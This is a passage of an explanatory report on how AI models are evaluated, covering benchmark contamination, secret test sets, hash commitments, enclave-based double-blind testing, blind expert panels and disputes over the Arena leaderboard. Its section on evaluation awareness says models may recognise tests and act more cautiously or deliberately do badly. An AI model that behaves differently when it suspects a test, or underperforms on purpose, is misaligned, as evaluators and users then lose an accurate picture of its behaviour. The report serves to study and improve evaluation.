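- Paraphrases. Developers usually filter out exact copies of known tests. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that rewordings, fragments of solutions and synthetic data derived from the originals can remain.
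- API logs. Outsiders usually test a proprietary model through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. Every question then passes through the developer's computers, which may record it.
- Tuning to a known format. A developer can write thousands of practice questions in the style of a popular test without copying any of them.

People disagree about whether the last of these is cheating. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls it "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test items enter the training data. Both can produce a score that overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar work.

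### What contamination adds to a score

Early evidence came from comparing old and new questions. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, and the sample was small, so researchers began deliberately training models on test questions.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one such experiment with a small open-weight model. The model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. Training on the tests therefore produced more than half the improvement that the largest clean dataset did, with about one-ninetieth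 of the data.

Test tasks that leak into training data may inflate the scores of larger models more. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of models from scratch on data containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more from any given number of copies.

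The most direct evidence about released models comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Its researchers gave four open base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep generating text after the answer. Some models produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the official answer all matched the original, ignoring spacing and capitalization. One model even reproduced a misspelling of "example" from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

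The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked (%) | Original average (%) | Average with leaked items marked wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

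After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted scores can understate a model's true ability, because it might have solved some leaked items anyway. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score, for example, drops from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely too low. The scores can also overstate ability, because the method misses any item that a model learned from but does not recite. ERNIE also recited 34.6% of the main GPQA set, a science test. Epoch AI and CAISI used a smaller version of that test for their reruns, and those reruns cannot detect contamination.

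Finished models show more ambiguous signs. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks that a program grades with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden requirements that it had not been given, while its predecessor did so on one. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is weak evidence because a model could have learned standard vocal ranges from a music textbook. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites stronger evidence from an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model still followed the hidden rule.

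Paraphrases are harder to trace because developers rarely publish their training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates". These are training examples worded differently from a test item that still teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

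The researchers then trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles built around short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of a realistic rate, scores on the half without duplicates in training still rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much such contamination could add to a score, not how much it added to Olmo's.

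### Inflated scores and changed rankings

A customer choosing between two models cares mainly about which is better. If every developer's training data contain the same tests, all the scores may rise together without changing the ranking.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether contamination changes how models rank by comparing 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell 17 places on the reworded versions, which shows that the method could detect serious contamination.

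That finding is reassuring about the models it covers, most of them from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The ERNIE result suggests that it may not hold for newer models, where one developer's data can be far more contaminated than another's. The two methods also score models differently. Xiao and Cheng still credit a model that solves the reworded question, while the benchleaking researchers give no credit for a leaked item.

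Many safety decisions depend on a model's absolute score, so a stable ranking of models doesn't help much. Contamination of a dangerous-capability test would probably make a model look more dangerous than it is. But contamination of a refusal test gives false reassurance, because a model that has learned to refuse the known harmful requests may still comply with new ones. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for tests of safeguards than for leaderboards.

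### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

ARC Prize divides the tasks in its ARC-AGI benchmarks, which require a model to work out unstated rules, into three sets. Anyone can practise on the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, so developers could in principle record the tasks. It uses the private set only for systems it can run offline. OpenAI's o3 took only the semi-private test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) attributes this to the risk of tasks leaking through APIs.

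ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it measured that score itself on hidden tasks. Verified models appear on its official leaderboard and receive a badge. Developers can still announce their own results, but ARC Prize warns that these often involve different tasks and prompting, so readers can't compare them fairly.

Because the public cannot inspect the hidden tasks, ARC Prize has recruited academics to oversee the process. The first four are the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. They are to audit the testing method and help write open guidance for other test-makers. Outsiders must trust these academics, whose reputations are at stake, as well as ARC Prize. But ARC Prize chose the panel itself, and five AI companies help fund ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says donations do not affect testing or scores.

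### What a gap between public and private scores can show

Many other benchmarks combine open and hidden tasks. AILuminate tests how models respond to hazardous requests. It has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, publishes only illustrative examples.

A model that scores 70% on a test's public tasks and 60% on its private ones looks as if it has trained on the public ones, but chance alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose that there are 400 public and 50 private tasks, equally difficult, and that the model's true success rate is 60% on both. The standard error of the difference is

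√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = √(0.0006 + 0.0048) ≈ 0.073,

or 7.3 percentage points. In 95% of such comparisons, the gap will fall within 1.96 times that figure, so a gap under about 14 points is within sampling error.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 private tasks. An unlimited supply of public tasks would lower the threshold only from 14.4 points to 13.6, whereas 100 private tasks would lower it to 10.7. To detect a true inflation of 10 points four times out of five, an evaluator needs about 350 private tasks, which is a lot of work if experts have to write each one.

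The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, but they may not be. Xiao and Cheng tested this on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. Uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version because the rewording had made it harder. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the drop in score of a model known to be uncontaminated from that of the model being tested. Evaluators can do the same if they have a model that finished training before the public tasks appeared.

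A small gap between a model's scores on public and private tasks does not prove that the model is uncontaminated. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, comparing scores on the seen and unseen halves would not have revealed the contamination, because both were inflated by the same amount. Private tasks that closely resemble the public ones give little protection against this inflation. But the more the two sets differ, the weaker a gap in scores is as evidence of contamination.

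### Errors that outsiders could not see in FrontierMath

Epoch AI publishes only a few sample problems from FrontierMath and keeps the rest secret from most developers, though not from OpenAI, which funded the test. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and a program checks the models' final answers.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of a test, addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Until then, readers had been comparing scores on a test whose faults they could not see. An error in a problem does not always change the expected answer, so the old scores may have been off by far less than 42 points. But when the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, and a few such losses can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

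Public tests can be just as faulty, as τ-Bench Airline was, but two outside teams found its faults because anyone could inspect the tasks. With FrontierMath, the public depended on Epoch AI to search for errors and report what it found, which it did. A less scrupulous owner could have stayed silent or corrected only the errors that hurt a favoured model.

A small confidential audit would have exposed errors this common. If 42% of the problems contain errors, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.58¹⁰) of encountering at least one flawed problem. The reviewer must be able to recognise the errors, which is hard in research-level mathematics. Even so, the owner of a secret test can let outsiders check a sample without giving it to developers, and FrontierMath is a strong argument for doing so routinely.

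If an answer key contains errors, a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers has probably seen the key, unless they are mistakes that a solver would naturally make.

### Committing to the tasks in advance

The owner of a secret test could also change it after seeing the results, for example by dropping tasks that a favoured model did badly on. A cryptographic hash makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find another file that gives the same string.

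An evaluator can use a hash as follows:

1. Before the test, it puts the tasks, answer keys and grading rules into one file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it with the date.
3. It runs the test and reports the scores while keeping the file secret.
4. When it retires the tasks, it publishes the whole file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the one from step 2.

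The random number stops people from guessing the contents of a short file and confirming the guess by hashing it.

If the two hashes match, the evaluator did not alter the file in between. A match does not show that the answers were right, that the developer had never seen the tasks, or that the evaluator reported the scores honestly. A dishonest evaluator could publish hashes for ten different tests and later reveal only the one with a convenient result. To prevent this, evaluators should announce in advance which hash belongs to which evaluation. An owner who finds an error during the test can still correct it, but has to publish a new hash so readers will know something changed.

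Separate hashes for each task would also let outsiders inspect a sample early. An evaluator could publish 500 hashes, wait for a public lottery draw and use the winning numbers to select 50 tasks. Readers would then know that the evaluator had not picked its best tasks to reveal.

### The double-blind pilot, step by step

Hashes do not prevent leaks through APIs. For illustration, if each test through an API had a 5% chance of putting the questions into the developer's later training data, the chance of at least one leak after ten tests would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Evaluators often rely on contracts that forbid logging, but a contract does not prevent mistakes in the developer's data systems.

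Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem" between evaluator and developer. The evaluator needs to run the model but does not want to reveal the test questions, which may themselves be hazardous, and the developer does not want to hand over the weights.

The pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used a secure enclave to address both concerns. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the general procedure:

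1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other special privileges.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed hash of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write compatible code.
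5. Each party uploads its real files and code to the enclave. It can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a tool confirms that they call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party or parties they chose.

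AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each used this system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The benchmark consortium MLCommons maintains AILuminate. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff encrypted them and graded the responses. The Singapore institute used private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

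The pilot improved on a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute because both sides now had something to protect. The rehearsal had used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. However, Trask and colleagues report no test scores, so their report is evidence about the method, not about how safe Gemini is.

### What attestation proves and what it leaves open

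Attestation relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a hash of every layer of software as it loads. Anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected. If both checks pass, the enclave is running the expected software. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to fake an attestation.

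The pilot did not fully achieve that level of assurance, for reasons that Trask and colleagues disclose. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of it or confine it to the approved functions, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also cannot reproduce builds of the enclave's operating system, so they can't confirm that a given hash corresponds to the published source code.

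The third weakness is that the evaluators had to place some trust in Google, the company they were hiding their prompts from. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the machine, but here Google owned the machine, developed the model under test and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation.

The arrangement still offers much better protection than an ordinary API. Prompts sent through an API can end up in training data because someone forgot to exclude a log. In the enclave, Google would probably have had to extract the prompts deliberately. The pilot is therefore good evidence that evaluators can prevent accidental leaks, but weaker evidence that they can keep secrets from a determined developer.

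Even a perfect attestation would not show that the prompts were well chosen, that the graders were right, or that customers receive the model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it, but developers would have to attach the identifiers in a way that outsiders could verify.

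It is also unclear how soon the method will work for the most capable models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was over a year old at the time of the announcement. It ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues present secure clusters of processors as future work. They put the extra computation at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. Agents would also be harder to test, because they often need internet access and an enclave has to restrict outgoing messages.

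Double-blind testing also gives up some of the benefits of open records, because the developer can't see the prompts or responses and the public sees even less. The developer can't point out grading errors, and it can't fix a weakness unless the evaluator describes it.

### Test owners with something to sell

Secrecy gives great influence to whoever owns the test, and some owners sell services to the companies they rank. The main example in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on private evaluators, is Scale AI. It has sold services to developers including OpenAI and Cohere, and it runs SEAL, a leaderboard based on private tasks. A company in that position has a reason to design tests that suit its clients' models, and outsiders cannot examine the tasks to check whether it has.

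The essay argues that bias can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. If the same experts write training data for a client and later grade its model, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. To test this, researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the experts at two rival companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' responses to 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude did so 61% of the time.

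The choice of judge therefore changed the result by about 12 points. The simulation is only weak evidence about Scale AI, because language models stood in for the human experts and a real company can use different people for the two jobs. It also applies only to tests that depend on taste, since an expert's preferences matter much less when each question has one correct answer.

The essay recommends that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as financial firms do. Using several evaluators with different clients would also help, since they are unlikely to share the same bias. Truong and colleagues would also publish the test design, so that outsiders could at least see whether the choice of skills favours someone. These measures reduce the problem, but a client's rivals still have to trust the owner's account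 of what is in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Secrecy cannot solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the task. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at telling when they are in an evaluation, although researchers are starting to make progress on the problem. A model that notices may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or may deliberately do badly.

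A model can't recognise secret tasks from memory, but there may still be other clues that it is being tested, such as an unusually tidy set of files, an invented company or a request for bomb-making instructions with no context. A secret safety test made of short, blunt requests may be easy to recognise even if none of it was in the model's training data.

An evaluator can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles ordinary use. If the model refuses more often in the first version, its refusal rate on obvious tests is a poor guide to how often it refuses real users. If the two rates are the same, the model may be unaffected by the signs, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. The model's reasoning can help distinguish these cases if the evaluator can read it and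 it mentions any suspicion of being tested.

Disguising a test can also conflict with keeping its tasks secret. An evaluator who sends realistic tasks through an ordinary customer account makes the test harder for both the model and the developer to detect. But every task then passes through the developer's systems and may end up in the training data for the next model.

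## The case for expert panels that do not know whose work they grade

Keeping tasks secret protects the answer key, but much professional work doesn't have one. Two lawyers can write different memos on the same question, and both can be good. Supporters of expert panels argue that the best available measure of such work is the judgement of people who do it for a living. They also want the grading to be blind, because a grader who distrusts chatbots may mark down a memo with a model's name on it, and one who works for the developer may mark it up. Hiding the name guards against both biases, even if the evaluator doesn't know which graders have them.

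Evaluators can also score such work with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. This costs less because a non-specialist or an LLM judge can apply the rubric. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, object that whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what makes an answer good. A memo gets no credit under a rubric for raising a problem nobody anticipated, whereas an expert who compares two memos side by side can give credit for it.

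### What clinical trials show about blinding

Medical researchers have measured how much it matters to hide from assessors which treatment each patient received. In some trials, two people assess the same outcome in the same patients, but only one of them knows who received the new treatment. Because the patients are the same, a consistent difference between the two assessments suggests that this knowledge influenced the assessor.

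Assessors who know which treatment a patient received tend to see more benefit. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that on subjective scales, such as ratings of how severe an illness looks, they exaggerated the effect by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). At that rate, they would report a true improvement of 0.5 standard deviations as about 0.73. On subjective yes-or-no outcomes, a treatment with no effect would have seemed to cut the odds of a bad result by 36%. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found exaggeration of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

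The difference disappeared in comparisons that pooled subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as deaths. An assessor's hopes can hardly bias a count of deaths. Blind grading therefore matters most for memos, designs and research plans, and adds little when a program grades the work with hidden tests.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and concluded, more cautiously, that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, but only modestly. Most of the studies compared separate trials, which can differ in ways other than blinding. For yes-or-no outcomes, the one analysis that adjusted for how well trials concealed the allocation of patients showed no exaggeration.

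The bias found in trials may differ in size when people grade AI work. Trial assessors often hope that the treatment works, so their errors tend to favor it, while graders of AI work may be enthusiastic about AI or may fear for their jobs. An evaluator could measure the bias directly by giving the same work to two randomly chosen groups of graders and telling only one group whose work it is.

### How to run a blind panel

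A sound protocol settles the rules before anyone grades and reveals the names at the very end:

1. Recruit graders from outside the developer who do the kind of work in question, and match them to tasks within their own specialty.
2. Write down which comparisons will count, how to treat ties and when to discard a rating.
3. Put every piece of work into the same format, and remove names from the text and the file properties.
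4. Draw the pairs at random, and randomise which piece the grader sees first.
5. Have each grader work alone and give a reason for each preference.
6. Give some pairs to several graders and measure how often they agree.
7. Ask the graders to guess who produced each piece.
8. Analyse the results under coded labels, and reveal the names only when the analysis is complete.

Model names have to stay hidden during the analysis because an analyst who sees a favoured model losing by two points may find a reason to discard a few ratings. Feng and colleagues fixed their statistical plan in advance, and their statistician carried it out without knowing which system was which.

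Asking graders to guess who wrote each piece of work helps show whether the blinding worked. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built software that writes medical case reports, and tested both which reports clinicians preferred and whether they could tell who had written them. With two possible authors, graders who can't tell them apart will guess right about half the time, usually between 40 and 60 times in 100. Graders can score higher even when the blinding worked, because a grader who assumes that people write better than models will guess correctly whenever the human's work is better.

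### OpenAI's panel for professional work

OpenAI used a blind panel for GDPval, a test of how well models do the paid work of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the test's 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task takes a professional seven hours on average and produces something like a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. OpenAI published the instructions and reference files for 220 tasks.

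For those 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human professional's.

The result is more credible because a competitor's model came first in a test that OpenAI designed, paid for and ran. But OpenAI also chose the occupations, recruited the task writers and set up the models, and blind grading could not remove the influence of those choices. The tasks also come with full instructions and leave out work that depends on conversation with colleagues or on proprietary software, so the 47.6% result doesn't mean that the model could do nearly half of anyone's job.

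Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Suppose that one piece in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives p ≈ 0.82. Errors at that rate pull every result towards 50%. If a model's work were truly better in 30% of pairs, the panel would prefer it in 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18, or about 37%. A noisy panel can thus make a weak model look closer to the professionals than it is. Some disagreement will be a matter of taste, however, and then neither expert has made an error.

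### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a panel makes 200 independent comparisons between a model and a professional, and each wins about half. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 percentage points. A model that wins 54% of the comparisons may be better than the professional, or may have a true rate of 47%. Halving the margin takes 800 comparisons. At an hour each, that is about five months of full-time work for one expert, and experts are expensive. OpenAI offers an automated grader for GDPval because of the cost, though it does not consider the program a full substitute.

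Comparisons are often not independent. OpenAI had each model attempt every published GDPval task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. If all of them were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points. If the nine comparisons on a task always came out the same way, the panel would have only 220 independent results and a margin of nearly 7 points. The true margin is between the two. Adding graders narrows it only up to a point, after which the evaluator needs more tasks to narrow it further.

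### Physicians comparing clinical answers

Feng and colleagues used faster comparisons and more recent models. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. They tested the tool alongside GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of 149 practising physicians made 1,156 comparisons, each within the physician's own specialty. For every question, the survey software drew two of the four systems at random, gave both answers the same layout and randomised their positions.

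About two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the main analysis uses their ratings. The rest also saw citations, which could reveal which system wrote an answer because each system cites sources in its own way. The score is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
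| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence came first on every measure and GPT-5.5 last. LLM judges given the same pairs generally picked the same winner but ranked the others differently.

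OpenEvidence, the winner, helped plan the study's data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Only 1.8% responded. The researchers themselves have no affiliation with the company, and they released the questions, answers and ratings for others to check.

About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and may have liked its familiar style. The tool scored +33.8 on accuracy among account holders and +22.6 among the others, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but probably not most of it. On 187 questions from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark, it scored +14.1 on accuracy.

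Length may have mattered more. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs. Its accuracy score was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. Longer answers may really have been more accurate, or the physicians may have mistaken detail for accuracy. Answer length was not randomized, so the study can't separate these explanations.

The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five measures, which is too little time to look up many sources. In the main analysis, they rated the quality of sources without seeing the citations, so those ratings may partly reflect a general impression.

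The reported agreement between physicians was 74% to 77%, but this counts two ratings as agreeing if they are within one step of each other on a five-point scale, a standard that random ratings would meet 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the measures and was only 0.09 for ease of verification. An average over many comparisons can still be reliable when single ratings are noisy, but this panel was too small to rank the systems within a specialty. Each of the 30 specialties had about 39 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 points even before dividing the comparisons among the four systems.

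An earlier study by Vishwanath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion: general-purpose models outperformed specialised tools on several measures. Twelve physicians from one institution scored each answer separately against a rubric. The questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In both studies, the type of product that supplied the questions scored higher. Physicians may ask different tools different questions, and hiding the tools' names from graders does not correct for that.

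### Arena's public vote

Arena, a leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses blind comparison on a far larger scale but does not require expert graders. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports and online games. On a scale like Arena's, a model rated R_A beats one rated R_B with probability

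1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to about 51%. The published ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. This method gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and it can rank two models that were never compared directly if they have opponents in common. But it assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance. It also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C.

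*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on user votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. A person who asks about a drug interaction usually can't tell which of two confident answers is correct. More votes reduce sampling error but don't correct a mistake that most voters make.

### The dispute over private testing

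The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for Arena rose to second place there in early April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled, because the version they could use seemed worse than some models ranked below the tuned one. Voters still didn't know whose answers they were reading, so the blinding had not failed.

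Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in early 2025. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. To see how much this could raise a company's score, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

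Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from noise. The best score among 10 equally good variants is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above their true rating, and the best among 27 is about 2 standard errors above it. The intervals in the experiment imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points by luck and would appear to win 53% of votes against an equally good model.

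Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The two calculations are compatible, because more votes mean less noise to exploit. Singh and colleagues' claim that ten variants could raise a score by about 100 points has much weaker support. It comes from a simulation, and Arena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants.

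New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove an advantage gained by selecting the variant whose style voters like best. Arena considers such selection legitimate, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. The selection helps someone choosing a pleasant chatbot, but it may mislead someone who reads the rating as a measure of general ability.

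The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply did not address the hidden scores. Publishing all 27 would show how much a company's models vary and how many attempts the published score took. Arena said that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's leaderboard policy, published in September 2025, allows only generally available models on the list, which addresses the problem with Maverick but not the unpublished scores.

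The two sides also disagree about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of it, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in 34% of contests, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows.

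Developers can use this data to prepare for the test. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment does not show whether the win rate would rise as much with human voters.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena is defending its own product. But anyone can check some of the claims, because Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes.

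### Recognising an author by style

A model's habits can still identify it after its name is removed. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI cleaned the file names but left the work unchanged. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, which a grader could have learned to recognise after a few examples.

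Graders can also favor a familiar style without ever identifying the author. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025), a team from Google DeepMind and a group of climate scientists, suspect that this happened in *CLINB*, a test of answers to questions about climate change. They recruited 40 academics, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, who helped produce and compare answers with the aid of a Gemini model. When these experts later compared answers from several models, their comparisons gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,015 and GPT-5 a rating of 906. That gap means they would prefer Gemini in about 65% of direct comparisons.

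Senior scientists on the project then rejudged 72 comparisons on which the experts had disagreed with an LLM judge. They rated GPT-5 ahead, 1,040 to 943, though these ratings have margins of more than 100 points either way. Huebscher and colleagues think the experts had grown used to Gemini's presentation, while GPT-5 was terser and used more mathematical notation. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The experts also marked GPT-5 down for a lack of images, which the scientists considered secondary.

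An evaluator can reduce the problem by recruiting graders who have not worked with any of the models, or by comparing users with non-users, as Feng and colleagues did. Rewriting all the work in one neutral style would hide the author better, but it could introduce or fix errors. In a legal memo or a slide deck, the presentation is also part of what the client pays for.

Impartial experts still disagree about what matters. On most of the climate questions in *CLINB*, the experts' preferences contradicted each other or formed a cycle, in which one answer beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. A single rating hides this, but if the evaluator also publishes the graders' reasons, readers can see whether a model lost because of its facts or its formatting. According to the graders in GDPval, for example, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude,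 Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions.

### What graders cannot see in the finished work

A panel judges the finished work, not how the model produced it. A memo may be the model's first attempt or the best of twenty, and a person may have corrected it. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5 produce four versions of each piece of work and used another copy of the model to select one. Together with instructions to check its work more carefully, this raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 percentage points. A customer who runs the model once without those instructions should expect weaker results.

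Polished work can also hide invented evidence. Between 10% and 25% of the references that models supplied for *CLINB* did not exist, even though Huebscher and colleagues found that the answers often showed PhD-level understanding. A grader who spends two minutes on a comparison will miss most of the invented references. Someone should check references separately and give every grader the results, in the same form for human and machine work.

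Transcripts can reveal things that a panel misses, such as discarded attempts, outside help and copied solutions. They also usually reveal the author, so reviewers should open them only after the panel has submitted its grades.

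## The case for confidential access inside the company

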